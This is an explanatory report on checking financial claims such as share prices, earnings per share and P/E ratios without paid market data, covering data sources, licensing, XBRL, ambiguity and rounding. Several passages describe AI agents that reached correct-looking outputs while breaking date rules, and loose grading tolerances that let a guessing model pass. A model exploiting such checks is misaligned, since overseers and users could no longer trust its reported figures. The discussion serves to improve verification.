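# Verifying financial figures without proprietary market and company data

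## Financial figures, their official records and automated claim checking

Financial fact-checking compares a statement about a company or its shares, such as a price, a profit, a forecast or some ratio of these, with the record that would confirm or refute it. Some of these records are free to read online, while others require contracts that cost thousands of dollars a month and restrict how customers can use the data. Language models now write much financial prose, and developers have built automated systems to check it, often with access only to the free records.

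Consider a paragraph of the kind that a language model produces when someone asks about a stock. The company is fictitious.

> Shares of Kesterfield Pumps closed at $48.20 on Tuesday, giving the company a market value of $12.05 billion. The stock trades at 20 times earnings. Kesterfield earned $0.63 a share in the third quarter, ahead of the $0.60 that analysts expected.

The five figures look alike on the page, but they come from different places, and Kesterfield itself answers for only one of them.

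### The figures and who keeps them

A share price is the amount paid for one share in a particular trade. The closing price is the one that an exchange publishes for the end of its trading day, and a newspaper that gives a price for a date generally means this one. If Kesterfield is listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), for example, its closing price comes from the NYSE. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, publishes the exchanges' fee proposals. One of these, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026), describes a summary message that the NYSE sends to paying customers every minute, with the exchange's opening, high, low and closing prices for each security and the number of shares traded.

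American shares also trade outside their home exchange. Exchanges report their trades to central processors, which merge them into a single stream called the consolidated tape. Tape A covers shares listed on the NYSE, Tape C covers those listed on Nasdaq, and Tape B covers the rest. The NYSE administers Tapes A and B, and Nasdaq administers Tape C. According to DataCT's *New Agreements Required for Tape A, B and C Market Data* (2026), DataCT expects to become the sole administrator of all three tapes on April 1, 2027, and every organization that receives or distributes the data must sign new agreements before March 1. The data feeds will not change.

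Market capitalization, called "market value" in the sample, is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding. If Kesterfield has 250 million shares, a price of $48.20 gives a market capitalization of $12.05 billion. The price comes from the exchange and the share count from the company. The market capitalization itself originates with whichever website, terminal or language model multiplies them, and no office keeps an official record of it.

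Earnings per share is a company's profit over a period divided by the average number of shares during that period. A quarterly profit of $157.5 million over 250 million shares comes to $0.63. Kesterfield is responsible for this figure. A company usually announces its earnings per share in a press release, then includes it in a formal report to the SEC. Form 10-K is the annual report, with accounts that an outside auditor has examined, and Form 10-Q is the shorter, unaudited quarterly report. The SEC publishes both on EDGAR, its free public database.

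A printed table of accounts may contain 0.63 in several places, and a program cannot always determine which quarter each belongs to. Companies therefore also tag the numbers in their filings in XBRL, a machine-readable format that labels each number with a concept, a period and a unit. Kesterfield's entry would have the concept "EarningsPerShareBasic", the period from July 1 to September 30, the unit US dollars per share and the value 0.63. A program can use these tags to find the figure without interpreting the report's text.

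The price-to-earnings ratio, like market capitalization, is calculated from other figures. It divides the share price by earnings per share, giving the number of dollars an investor pays for one dollar of annual profit. Kesterfield's ratio of 20 is its $48.20 share price divided by $2.41, its earnings per share over the last four quarters. Some publishers divide by forecast earnings instead and get a different ratio.

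The remaining figure, $0.60, is the analyst consensus. Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast the earnings of the companies they follow, and data compilers such as Bloomberg, FactSet and LSEG collect and average these forecasts. The compiler decides which forecasts to include and when one is too old to count, so it is both the originator and the keeper of the consensus. No public body holds a copy.

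| Figure in the sample | Originator | Record that would settle it | Free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing price, $48.20 | The exchange | The exchange's closing price | Through websites that republish it |
| Market value, $12.05 billion | Whoever multiplies | None of its own; the closing price and the company's share count | Share count on EDGAR, price through websites |
| Price-to-earnings ratio, 20 | Whoever divides | None of its own; the closing price and four quarters of earnings | Earnings on EDGAR, price through websites |
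| Earnings per share, $0.63 | The company | The company's filed report | Yes, on EDGAR |
| Analyst consensus, $0.60 | The data compiler | The compiler's database | Only where someone republishes it |

### Terminals, feeds and what they cost

A data terminal is a subscription service, with its own software, that shows most of these records on one screen. The Bank of England's *Renewal of Bloomberg Terminals* (2026) describes the product as real-time access to financial data, analytics, trading tools and news. A licensed feed sends the same kind of data to a computer as a stream of messages.

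Bloomberg does not advertise a price for its terminal, but public bodies have to disclose what they pay. A Bank of England notice puts the renewal of its Bloomberg contract at £4.67 million before tax for two years from March 2026. The Bank awarded the contract without competition, saying that Bloomberg is the only supplier of this data. *Bloomberg Terminal License 2026*, a notice from Canada's federal purchasing department (PSPC), records a payment of 50,406.99 Canadian dollars for twelve months from March 2026. Neither notice gives the number of licences. The singular "License" in the Canadian title suggests one workstation, and the department describes the terminal as a dedicated workstation that several authorized people can share.

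A third-party figure is consistent with this. CostBench's *All Bloomberg Terminal Plans & Pricing*, a page on a website that tracks software prices, lists a single subscription at $2,665 a month, or $31,980 a year. The figure deserves some caution because in April 2026 the same site announced, in CostBench's *Bloomberg Terminal Pricing Change* (2026), that Bloomberg had cut its top price by 91.7%, from $32,000 to $2,700 per user per year. That is a cut of eleven twelfths, exactly what results from mistaking a monthly price for an annual one. The site attributes the alert to an "agent-driven pricing pipeline", so the most likely explanation is that a program misread the unit and no person caught it.

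Market data prices have been rising faster than customers' budgets. WatersTechnology's *Market data cost increases slow, but prices still outmatch budgets* gives average renewal increases at the major vendors of 14% in 2022, 18% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 10% in 2025, while budgets for market data grew by 2% to 4%. A customer who took the average increase in each of those years would now pay about 70% more than before the 2022 increase. Customers negotiate separately, so what they pay varies widely. In the research behind these numbers, which Mondo Visione's *Index, Ratings And Terminals Pricing Inflation Slows* (2026) summarizes, some firms paid up to 13 times as much as others for similar index data.

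Exchanges, by contrast, publish their prices for data feeds. On the price list of NYSE (2025), access to the Integrated Feed, the exchange's broadest product, costs $8,400 a month. Customers whose computers process the data, rather than display it to a person, also pay a "non-display" fee of $22,400 a month for each category of use, and customers who pass the data on pay $4,400 more. A system that needs only last-sale prices could use the narrower NYSE Trades feed, which costs $1,500 a month for access and $3,000 for non-display use. An automated checker that reads a price and compares it with a sentence looks very much like non-display use, so the Trades feed would cost about $4,500 a month for one exchange's trades.

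The consolidated tape costs less per person. UTP Plan's *Data Policies* (2023), the terms for Nasdaq-listed shares, lists charges for real-time prices of $24 a month for a professional subscriber, $1 a month for a private individual and three quarters of a cent for a single query. A firm pays $3,500 a month for non-display use of the real-time feed. These charges will change with the new administrator. The SEC (2026) approved a fee schedule for the combined tape in June 2026, after the committee that runs the new plan asked for inflation-based increases in the fees for non-display use, access and real-time redistribution. The SEC had ordered the reorganization partly because the exchanges have a conflict of interest, as they jointly oversee the consolidated tape and each also sells private feeds.

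### What the contracts forbid

The licence may be a bigger obstacle for a checker than the price. Nasdaq's subscriber agreement bars subscribers from giving anyone else access to the data, and the UTP Plan terms also bar them from redistributing it. A person with a terminal can therefore look up Kesterfield's consensus and learn that the sample paragraph is wrong, but still lack the right to publish the consensus figure.

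Exchanges have begun to write rules for AI as well. Nasdaq's AI policy, *Data* (2024), bars customers from making its data accessible in an open-source model without written consent. Customers may use the data with a language model, or in retrieval-augmented generation (where a program fetches documents and passes them to the model), only behind access controls that Nasdaq can audit. A customer who fails to control access owes fees for all the information on the network. Customers may also owe fees for a model trained on the data, and when the contract ends they must delete any Nasdaq data the model has stored, unless Nasdaq agrees otherwise.

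The policy also requires a licence to distribute any work derived from the data, including data the customer has merged with other content. A verifier that printed the licensed price beside its verdict would clearly need a licence. It is less clear whether the word "refuted" alone is a derived work, though the policy's wording is broad enough for Nasdaq to argue that it is. The consolidated terms are narrower. The UTP Plan generally charges for data derived from a single security if the result contains price data, and a verdict alone contains none.

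AI systems can still use some licensed data. In September 2026 Bloomberg (2026) launched a connection that lets clients link the data they license to their own AI applications. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and databases. A bank can therefore give its internal checker much better evidence than a university laboratory or newspaper without such a contract can give its own.

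### What is free

Company filings on EDGAR are free, as are the press releases that companies post on their websites. A checker without a subscription therefore has the same first-hand record of a US-listed company's accounts as a bank does.

Prices are free with more restrictions. The UTP Plan charges subscribers nothing for prices at least 15 minutes old if the display carries a prominent notice such as "Data Delayed 15 minutes". End-of-day prices are also free, even for firms that redistribute them. Some websites pay to show live prices to the public. The NYSE charges $40,000 a month for the right to show its trades to an unlimited audience, and under the 2026 SEC notice the same fee now also covers its best bids and offers. The licence allows the data to be used only for information, not for trading, and requires the platform to have controls that prevent anyone from turning its display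 back into a data feed. An automated checker that collects prices from such a page at scale would be doing something close to what those controls are meant to prevent.

Free aggregators are websites that collect prices, company accounts and sometimes analysts' estimates from other suppliers and show them at no charge. Many also calculate market capitalization and price-to-earnings ratios themselves. These sites are convenient, and they may be the only evidence an open web search finds for a closing price or a consensus estimate. But the reader gets the number second-hand, often without its date or definition.

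### How an automated verifier works

A claim verifier is a system that takes a factual claim, looks for evidence and returns a verdict. *NUMTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which presents a collection of 15,514 real claims containing numbers or dates, describes the usual sequence as claim detection, evidence retrieval and verdict prediction.

The first step is to split the text into statements that the system can check one at a time. The Kesterfield paragraph contains a closing price, a market value, a ratio, a quarterly profit and a forecast. It also makes a sixth claim, that the company did better than analysts expected, which is easy to miss because it has no number of its own. This claim depends on both the profit and the forecast. If the consensus forecast was $0.65, the earnings figure is still right but the sentence as a whole is misleading.

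The system next searches for evidence. It can use the claim itself as the query, but this often works poorly because the page that would settle the claim may use none of the same words. V and colleagues therefore also had a language model turn each claim into narrower questions, and searched for those too. They kept the top ten results for each query and removed pages from more than 150 fact-checking sites so that the system could not simply copy a human's verdict. For Kesterfield, searching "What was Kesterfield's earnings per share in the third quarter?" might return the 10-Q, while searching for Tuesday's close will most likely return an aggregator.

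The system then ranks the passages, keeps a few of the best and compares them with the claim. The comparison has to cover what the numbers refer to as well as the numbers themselves. One claim in the collection was that under a Republican tax plan US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence contained both numbers, but the increase applied to only 8 million households with incomes up to about that level, and the correct verdict was "false".

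The comparison is easier to study when the right document is supplied. *FINDVER* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,400 claims that financial experts wrote about 523 annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's database. The experts made false claims by altering true ones so that the report contradicted them. Checking some claims required only a figure from the text or from one of the report's tables, of which there were typically about forty. Other claims required a calculation, or accounting knowledge that the report didn't explain. A system that does well on this test can read a filing, but the test doesn't show whether it can check Tuesday's closing price or the analysts' $0.60, which are recorded elsewhere.

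Both collections also leave out claims whose records the checker cannot reach, the case most likely to arise without licensed data. Zhao and colleagues allowed two answers, "entailed" and "refuted", and the document always contained enough to choose between them. V and colleagues allowed "true", "false" and "conflicting", and dropped claims whose original fact-checkers had given an unclear label or none. A verifier working on the open web needs a verdict for such claims, so this report uses three verdicts. A claim is *supported* when the evidence confirms it, as Kesterfield's 10-Q would confirm earnings of $0.63. It is *refuted* when the evidence contradicts it, as the same filing would if it gave $0.36. It is *unresolved* when the evidence found does neither, as would probably happen with the $0.60 figure if its only record is in a compiler's database.

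Developers also use such verdicts to train language models. A program converts each verdict into a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model toward answers that earn a higher reward. When the verifier approves a wrong claim, which is called a false accept, training rewards the model for its error.

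## What a figure must specify before it can be checked

A verifier can support or refute a claim only if the claim is either true or false. "The stock trades at 20 times earnings" may be neither, because it doesn't specify the measure of earnings, the period or the share price. More data, even from a Bloomberg terminal, would not resolve this.

### The identifying conditions

The designers of XBRL had to solve this problem for company accounts because a program reading a tagged number has no way to check its meaning with the company. In XBRL International's *Open Information Model 1.0*, a dimension is a piece of information that "serves to uniquely identify a fact" (quoted in Seattle Method, 2025, a blog on digital financial reporting). The core dimensions include the concept, entity, period and unit. Companies can add others, for instance to mark a number as belonging to one division.

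Seattle Method also gives an example of a complete fact: the assets of the consolidated company Microsoft as of June 20, 2017 were $241,086,000,000, in US dollars, to the nearest million. The date seems wrong, because Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30. A program that looked for a balance sheet dated June 20 would find nothing.

A claim about a share price or a ratio also needs an as-of time, because prices change through the day. Every number needs a stated or implied precision. A full specification for Kesterfield's ratio might look like this.

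| Condition | What "20 times earnings" would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Entity and share class | Kesterfield Pumps with its subsidiaries; common stock |
| Measure and definition | Share price divided by basic earnings per share, under US accounting rules, from all operations |
| Reporting period | The four quarters that ended on September 30, 2026 |
| Unit and currency | A plain ratio, with price and earnings both in US dollars |
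| As-of time | The NYSE close on Tuesday, November 17, 2026 |
| Precision | The nearest whole number |

A figure must specify the entity it describes, because a company's name can refer to several things. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company filings that each have two defensible answers. One is about Meta Platforms' operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for Family of Apps, the division that includes Facebook and Instagram. The division earned more than the whole company because Meta's other division lost money. Share classes can make an even larger difference. One Class A share of Berkshire Hathaway carries the economic rights of 1,500 Class B shares, so earnings per Class A share are 1,500 times earnings per Class B share.

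Underspecified questions seem to be a bigger obstacle than gaps in financial knowledge. When Wang and colleagues told five language models which interpretation of each question they meant, the models answered between 90% and 95% correctly. When the models had to find out by asking a simulated user, the best one answered 28.9% correctly.

### Figures that share a name

Most confusions involve a few pairs of figures that writers refer to by the same short name.

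GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the US rules for company accounts. Adjusted earnings are GAAP profit excluding items that management considers unrepresentative, such as the cost of closing a factory or paying employees in shares. Each company chooses its own exclusions, so an adjusted earnings figure needs to specify them.

Basic earnings per share, such as Kesterfield's $0.63, count only existing shares. Diluted earnings per share also count shares that could be created, for example when employees exercise stock options. If options could add 12.5 million shares to Kesterfield's 250 million, its diluted figure would be $0.60. Kesterfield would then have only matched the analysts' $0.60 forecast, if that forecast was diluted. The two figures are usually the same when a company makes a loss. AIM ImmunoTech's *Form 10 K for Year Ended December 31 2024* (2025), the annual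 report of a small Florida drug developer, shows both basic and diluted losses of $0.31 a share. The company left out 20.6 million options and warrants because counting them would have reduced the loss per share to about $0.23.

A trailing price-to-earnings ratio uses the earnings of the last four quarters, and a forward ratio uses a forecast, often for the next twelve months. If analysts expect profits to grow, the forward ratio is lower than the trailing one and the share looks cheaper.

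Companies also choose when their fiscal year ends. If a company's fiscal year ends in September, its fourth fiscal quarter runs from July to September, the third quarter of the calendar year. So two companies can both report "third-quarter earnings" for periods that don't overlap.

A company that sells or shuts a major business reports it separately as a discontinued operation. The company's total profit includes that business, but its profit from continuing operations does not. Revenue and expenses can be split the same way.

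### Is "the P/E is 20" true?

Suppose a share costs $100. Over the last four quarters, the company earned $4.00 a share under GAAP and $5.00 on its adjusted measure. Analysts forecast $6.25 for the next four quarters. Dividing the price by each figure gives price-to-earnings (P/E) ratios of 25, 20 and 16. A language model writes that the P/E is 20.

A checker who approved "the P/E is 20" because the adjusted earnings give exactly 20 would have to approve "the P/E is 25" and "the P/E is 16" in the same article for the same reason. An investor who then compared the 20 with a rival's GAAP ratio would think the share a fifth cheaper than it is.

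Publishers follow no single convention, so an unlabelled P/E doesn't necessarily use trailing GAAP earnings, which give 25. Intrinio, a data vendor, tells customers in its help page *Why do the values of your calculations sometimes differ from other sources* that almost every provider interprets data differently, even when the data is correct. Calling the figure false because it differs from 25 would also suggest that the writer got the number wrong, when the only fault may be a missing "adjusted".

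That leaves "incomplete", which seems right but needs a rule, or a checker could say it of almost anything. One workable rule is to compute the figure under every reading that a competent writer might have meant. The claim is supported if it holds under all of them, refuted if it holds under none, and otherwise unresolved. (Logicians call a similar treatment of vague sentences supervaluation.) On this rule "the P/E is 30" is refuted and "the P/E is above 15" is supported, even though we don't know which earnings the writer meant. "The P/E is 20" is unresolved until the wording or context rules out the other readings. If the wording specifies the earnings, the claim can be resolved, so "the P/E is 20 on trailing adjusted earnings" is supported and "the trailing GAAP P/E is 20" is refuted.

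### Right company, wrong figure

The same ambiguity appears when programs search the web for company figures. In *From Crawled to Published* (2026), Chen, Bilal and colleagues tested a web-search agent, a language model that answers questions using what it finds on the public web. Their test included 50 single-fact questions about company filings from LOONG, a benchmark of questions about long documents. They added "fiscal year 2024" to the questions to specify the period. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored below 0.2, while a system that searched the filings themselves scored 0.79.

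Chen and colleagues then audited the 38 questions on which the agent had scored zero. It had reliably found the right company but reported the wrong figure. In some cases the sources disagreed, for example when an amended annual report or a free aggregator gave a different number from the original filing. Other errors came from differing definitions. One company's filing gave administrative expenses of $10.1 million, while the agent's figure of $76.3 million included discontinued operations. The remaining errors came from changes in the number of shares. AIM ImmunoTech's loss per share, for example, was $0.12 in the filing and $30.92 on the web.

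AIM's own documents explain most of that gap. The company lost $17.32 million in 2024, or $0.31 a share on an average of 56,016,870 shares. In June 2025, AIM ImmunoTech (2025) announced a reverse split that merged every 100 shares into one, partly to raise the share price to the level its exchange required. Dividing the same loss by the adjusted average of 560,169 shares gives $30.92 a share, the figure on edgar.tools' *AIM ImmunoTech Inc*, a page that displays data from SEC filings.

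The $0.12 matches AIM ImmunoTech's results for the first quarter of 2024, when the company reported a loss of $5.8 million, or $0.12 a share. The benchmark's expected answer was therefore almost certainly a quarterly figure, while the agent gave the full-year loss per share, calculated with the new share count. Since the question specified fiscal year 2024, the agent arguably had the better answer.

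The edgar.tools page also mixes share counts from before and after the split. It lists a loss per share of $30.92 for 2024, on the new share count, and $0.60 for 2023, on the old one. Someone reading across the row would conclude that the loss per share had grown fiftyfold, but AIM's total loss fell by 40%. On the new share count, the 2023 figure would be about $60.

### How charitably to read a claim

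Chen and colleagues interpret the agent's errors charitably. They point out that the agent often reported a defensible value, and that their metric recorded these ambiguous cases as failures.

There is a good case for this view, because people leave out what they expect the reader to fill in. A journalist who writes that Kesterfield earned $0.63 a share has not been careless in omitting "basic", "GAAP" and "US". A checker that required all six conditions in every sentence would leave most financial journalism unresolved. A strict grader also has to choose one reading as correct, and that choice can determine the result. When Wang and colleagues graded the same GPT-4o answers against each of their two readings, the model scored 37.0% on the reading they expected a non-expert to assume and 12.1% on the other. They also showed the questions and source passages to five people, and fewer than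 8% reported noticing a second defensible answer. An answer key written by such people would contain one reading of each question, with no sign that another existed. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the researchers dropped 377 financial questions whose answers they could not reliably determine, some because the calculation was ambiguous or undefined.

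The objection to reading an underspecified figure charitably is that almost any number can then pass. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) list fourteen ways a financial question can be underspecified. They computed five correct answers to the question of what one Indian mutual fund had returned. The answers ranged from 13.66% to 15.67% a year, depending on the fees, the period and how the investor had paid in.

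A P/E ratio can also take up to sixteen values, depending on whether the earnings are GAAP or adjusted, basic or diluted, trailing or forward, and from continuing or total operations. If those values were spread evenly between 16 and 25, a checker that accepted any of them to within 1% would accept a band about 0.4 wide around each, and the bands would cover about 70% of the range. Real values would cluster, and some combinations would not exist, but a model that guessed would still have a good chance of passing.

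Yadav and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge would notice two kinds of wrong answer. A mislabel gives a figure the wrong name. For example, when asked for the net inflow into a category of funds (the money investors put in minus the money they took out), GPT-4.1 instead reported the month's change in assets, which was 2.9 times as large. A silent reading gives a figure that is correct on one interpretation of the question but doesn't mention that interpretation. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, saw the data and an explanation of each field. It marked every mislabel wrong but passed 42 of 52 silent readings of vague questions. Passing them was not quite a mistake, because a silent reading does answer a vague question as asked.

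A sensible policy is to interpret omissions charitably but hold a claim to what it states, since a wrong label can reverse a conclusion. In another test by Yadav and colleagues, models generated the claim that a category of funds had beaten the Nifty 50, an Indian share index, with returns of 8.2% against 7.6%. The 7.6% excluded dividends. The version of the index that includes them, which Indian regulators require for such comparisons, had returned 8.9%.

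Even when a claim omits a detail, a verifier should accept a reading only if someone might plausibly mean it. Wang and colleagues list $26.79 billion as one answer for General Electric's revenues, but this covers only sales that the company books at a single moment and excludes those it books gradually, as it performs a service. Hardly anyone who asks for General Electric's revenues wants that figure. An omission also matters only when it changes the answer, so Yadav and colleagues ignore any choice that moves the figure by less than the tolerance. AIM's report for 2024, for example, need not specify whether earnings per share are basic or diluted, because both are $0.31. When the choice does matter, Yadav and colleagues recommend stating the basis and naming the alternatives. A verifier could report, for instance, that the P/E is 20 on adjusted earnings and 25 under GAAP.

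### Rounding and tolerance

All of this assumes some rule for when two numbers agree. XBRL has a principled one. Each tagged number can carry a value called "decimals", written d below, that records how far the company rounded it. Under XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1*, which XBRL International finalised in February 2023, a reported value v stands for every number in the interval

v − 0.5 × 10^(−d) to v + 0.5 × 10^(−d).

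A value of 5,000 rounded to the nearest thousand has d = −3 and covers 4,500 to 5,500. The same rule applies to figures in prose, where the place of the last digit written sets the tolerance. Earnings of "$0.63" cover $0.625 to $0.635, and a P/E of "20" covers 19.5 to 20.5.

Calculations with rounded numbers need a wider tolerance. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* notes that correctly rounded figures often fail to add up exactly. Multiplying AIM's $0.31 by 100 gives $31.00, so a checker that required an exact match would wrongly reject $30.92. Rounding has a larger effect on ratios with small denominators. If a $1 share has earnings of $0.02, the unrounded earnings could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, and the P/E could be from 40 to 67.

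Most graders of AI answers use a fixed percentage tolerance instead. *FinLFQA* (2025) allows 1%, so 3.965 matches 3.97, and *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) allows 0.5%. When the question does not specify rounding, the grader in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) gives full credit only for an exact match and half credit for an answer within 1%. *EvoSkill* (2026) uses a weighted average over five tolerances from zero to 10% and treats a score below 0.8 as a failure. An answer that misses the exact value but passes the other four tests scores 0.70, so only an exact match passes. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which compared twelve models on Indian financial regulations, switching between an exact match, 0.1% and 1% moved individual models several places in the ranking.

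No single percentage tolerance suits every figure. One percent of Kesterfield's $48.20 share price is 48 cents, which could easily let through the closing price from the wrong day. One percent of 2024 is about twenty years, so a program that applied the tolerance to every number would accept fiscal 2023 in place of fiscal 2024. Wang and colleagues allow 1% on amounts but count a wrong fiscal year as an error. A claim that a company beat a forecast can depend on a single cent, so the checker has to compare the company's result with the forecast directly.

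The tolerance also determines which mistakes a grader can detect. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of radiotherapy calculations, includes an experiment with 97 kinds of deliberate error. Whether the grader caught an error depended on the error's size relative to the tolerance, and in one type of calibration problem it never detected the omission of either of two small correction factors. In finance, if a company's stock options would add 0.8% to its share count, a diluted figure mislabeled as basic will always pass a 1% test unless the checker also compares the labels.

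## Prices and ratios that hold only at one moment

"Kesterfield trades at $48.20" names a company and an exact price, but without a date, a checker can't tell whether it is true. The share closed at that price on Tuesday, November 17, and has probably traded at it on other days. If the checker finds $53.10 on a finance website in December, the writer may have made a mistake or may have written the sentence in November.

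This problem affects company figures less because each belongs to a reporting period. Third-quarter earnings still refer to the third quarter even if the company later restates them. A share price holds only at a particular moment, its as-of time. A newspaper article's date supplies that time. A language model's answer also has a date, but the price in it may come from a web page the model opened a minute earlier or from two-year-old training text, and the wording is the same either way. Without an as-of time, a reader can almost always neither confirm nor rule out a price that the share has ever traded near.

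A ratio calculated from a share price has the same as-of time as that price, but rounding keeps the ratio correct for longer. Kesterfield has annual earnings of $2.41 a share, so its P/E rounds to 20 at any price from $47.00 to $49.40. A statement that it trades at 20 times earnings might therefore stay true for a week, while a quoted share price of $48.20 might be out of date within a few seconds.

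### Four prices for the same Tuesday

Adding the date doesn't always settle the matter, because a reader could have seen several prices for Kesterfield that day.

| What the reader saw | Price | Moment it describes | Free record a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last trade, on a live feed at 2:10 p.m. | $47.95 | 2:10 p.m. | Rarely |
| Delayed quote, on a website at 2:10 p.m. | $47.80 | 1:55 p.m. | Rarely |
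| Official close | $48.20 | 4:00 p.m. | Usually |
| After-hours quote, at 5:30 p.m. | $50.10 | 5:30 p.m. | Rarely |

The last trade, or "last sale", is the most recent trade that counts toward the published price. On Nasdaq's feed, every trade carries codes that determine whether it counts. Trades outside regular hours generally don't, and neither do odd lots, which are trades smaller than the standard unit (typically 100 shares). For example, a purchase of 40 shares at $47.99 doesn't change the last sale.

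The official close usually comes from an auction at 4:00 p.m., when Nasdaq pools the waiting orders and finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. If a share has no closing auction, its official close is the last eligible trade before 4:00 p.m. For an exchange-traded fund without an auction, Nasdaq averages the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer from 3:58:00 to 3:59:55, so the official close can be a price at which nobody traded.

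An official close can also be older than its date suggests. Under a proposed NYSE rule (Federal Register, 2015), a share that last traded on Monday, at $10.00, would still have an official close of $10.00 on Tuesday and Wednesday.

Some data vendors treat the day's last sale as the official close. Before Nasdaq had an official close, according to Mondo Visione, many firms used the last eligible trade report that arrived by 4:01:30 p.m. Traders had 90 seconds to report a trade, so slow reports often set the closing price, sometimes at a price that was already out of date. Cboe's *Official Closing Price* explains that another exchange's closing auction can still produce the day's last sale of a Cboe-listed share. Because some vendors take that sale as the close, Cboe resends its official price at 4:10, 6:30 and 8:00 p.m.

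After-hours prices can be much further from the close. Nasdaq accepts extended-hours orders from 4:00 a.m. to 8:00 p.m., and companies often publish their results after regular trading ends. If Kesterfield did so on Tuesday, buyers might be offering $50.10 by 5:30 p.m. That figure is a quote, an offer that may never lead to a trade. A report on Tuesday evening that Kesterfield "is at $50.10" doesn't contradict a report that it "closed at $48.20".

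Delayed quotes are usually 15 minutes old, so a checker that records only when it opened the page will date the price 15 minutes too late. The delay can also be longer. One of the UTP Plan's sample notices is "Data Delayed 24 hours", which on a Tuesday afternoon would mean a price from Monday.

### Which prices a checker can still find later

Of these figures, closing prices have the best public records. A Library of Congress guide (2013) recommends old newspapers, since most big-city dailies printed closing prices for the three main US exchanges. It also recommends the *Daily Stock Price Record*, a printed Standard & Poor's series that covers the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange from 1962 and Nasdaq from 1968. The series ended in 2011, and not every library has it. For recent years, the easiest free sources are the historical price tables on aggregator websites.

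The other prices disappear quickly. A delayed quote on a web page stays up only until the next one replaces it, and few free sites archive after-hours quotes.

European law requires exchanges to keep free data available for slightly longer. Under a regulation from the European Commission (2025), which has applied to established exchanges since August 23, 2026, they must publish a daily file of delayed trades that anyone can download without registering. The file must stay up at least until the end of the next business day. Older data that an exchange has archived counts as "historical data", which the regulation does not require it to publish. ESMA (2024), the European Union's markets regulator, had already advised that people should have at least 24 hours to retrieve delayed data, and that deleting it sooner was unreasonable. Euronext promises on its *MiFID II* page to keep its own files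 available for 24 hours.

A checker that downloads these files every evening can later prove what a share cost at 11:20 on a given morning. A checker that hasn't saved the files and receives the claim a week later will probably have to buy the data, although the day's published high and low may still rule out the claimed price. The checker also needs to know which time zone the file uses. Euronext records trades in UTC, so a trade in Paris at 11:20 on a winter morning appears as 10:20.

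### The date described and the date published

A ratio combines figures with different dates. Suppose Kesterfield closed at $46.00 on October 20 and published its third-quarter results on November 10. The third quarter had ended by October 20, but its results weren't public, so the trailing P/E had to use the four quarters to June 30. If earnings for those quarters were $2.30 a share, a writer who gave the ratio as 20.0 that day was correct. Someone who checks it in December using the four quarters to September 30 will divide $46.00 by $2.41, get 19.1, and wrongly reject the writer's figure.

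Financial databases contain several kinds of date, and language models often confuse them. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the end of the period a figure covers, the day the figure became public, the day a change took effect, and the time someone entered the record in a database. In one of its cases, a fund manager's appointment took effect on December 23, but the fund disclosed it on December 25. An analysis that uses only what the public knew on December 24 has to leave that appointment out.

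A correct answer is weak evidence that a program used the right date. Bo and colleagues gave nine combinations of model and software 408 research tasks on a licensed Chinese database, and the combinations produced the right output on 16.2% to 36.8% of them. The researchers then audited 900 runs on 100 of the tasks. Of the 380 audited runs with the right output, 193 had broken a rule about dates, for example by using a report that came out after the cutoff or a company's current listing status in place of its past one. These mistakes either hadn't changed the answer or hadn't changed it enough to fail the check. When the researchers altered the data to expose such mistakes, 113 of the 193 programs gave a different answer or crashed.

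The remedy is a point-in-time record, which stores every version of a figure with the time it became available. A user can then look up what was public at noon on October 20 without seeing later versions. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a collection, built from 3.43 million document versions. It keeps old versions when new ones are added and excludes any document whose availability cannot be dated reliably.

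Web searches with a date filter can return information from after the cutoff. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra restricted its search for a question about Tesla to pages from before March 24, 2026. The search returned a page dated July 2, with the number of cars Tesla had delivered in the second quarter. Search engines can misdate pages, and publishers can add new content to a page that keeps its original date. A checker with only the open web therefore can't rely on a date filter to find out what people knew on a past day.

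Even prices from before the Second World War can be revised. Academics who study US shares mostly use the database of the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). In 2005, CRSP finished adding daily prices for 1925 to 1962, according to *Changes in CRSP Data*, a notice on a professor's page of historical returns at Dartmouth. The additions changed some old month-end prices and dividend dates, which changed many of the returns on the page. Someone who quoted one of those returns correctly in 2004 might have found a different figure there in 2006.

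### Adjusted closing prices

In a two-for-one split, a company replaces each share with two worth half as much, so the share price halves overnight but the owner loses nothing. A dividend has a similar but smaller effect. The price falls by roughly the value of the dividend on the ex-dividend date, the first day on which a buyer no longer gets the coming payment. Adjusted closing prices remove these drops by scaling down the earlier prices, so that the change between two dates reflects what an owner gained or lost.

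Norton (2010), in *Adjusted closing prices*, derives them from the growth of an investment over one day. Let C₀ be yesterday's close, C₁ today's close and D a dividend whose ex-dividend date is today. The owner starts the day with a share worth C₀ − D, having already earned the dividend, so

growth = C₁ ÷ (C₀ − D).

If a company splits each share into k shares today, the value of a holding changes by a factor of k × C₁ ÷ C₀, where C₀ is yesterday's closing price and C₁ is today's. Any series whose day-to-day ratios equal these growth factors is a series of adjusted prices.

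Publishers generally set the latest adjusted price equal to the actual close and work backwards. If a share closed at C₀ yesterday and goes ex-dividend today with a dividend of D, yesterday's adjusted price must be C₀ − D to give the right growth. This multiplies C₀ by (C₀ − D) ÷ C₀, and every earlier price must be multiplied by the same factor to preserve the ratios between them. A k-for-1 split multiplies every earlier price by 1 ÷ k.

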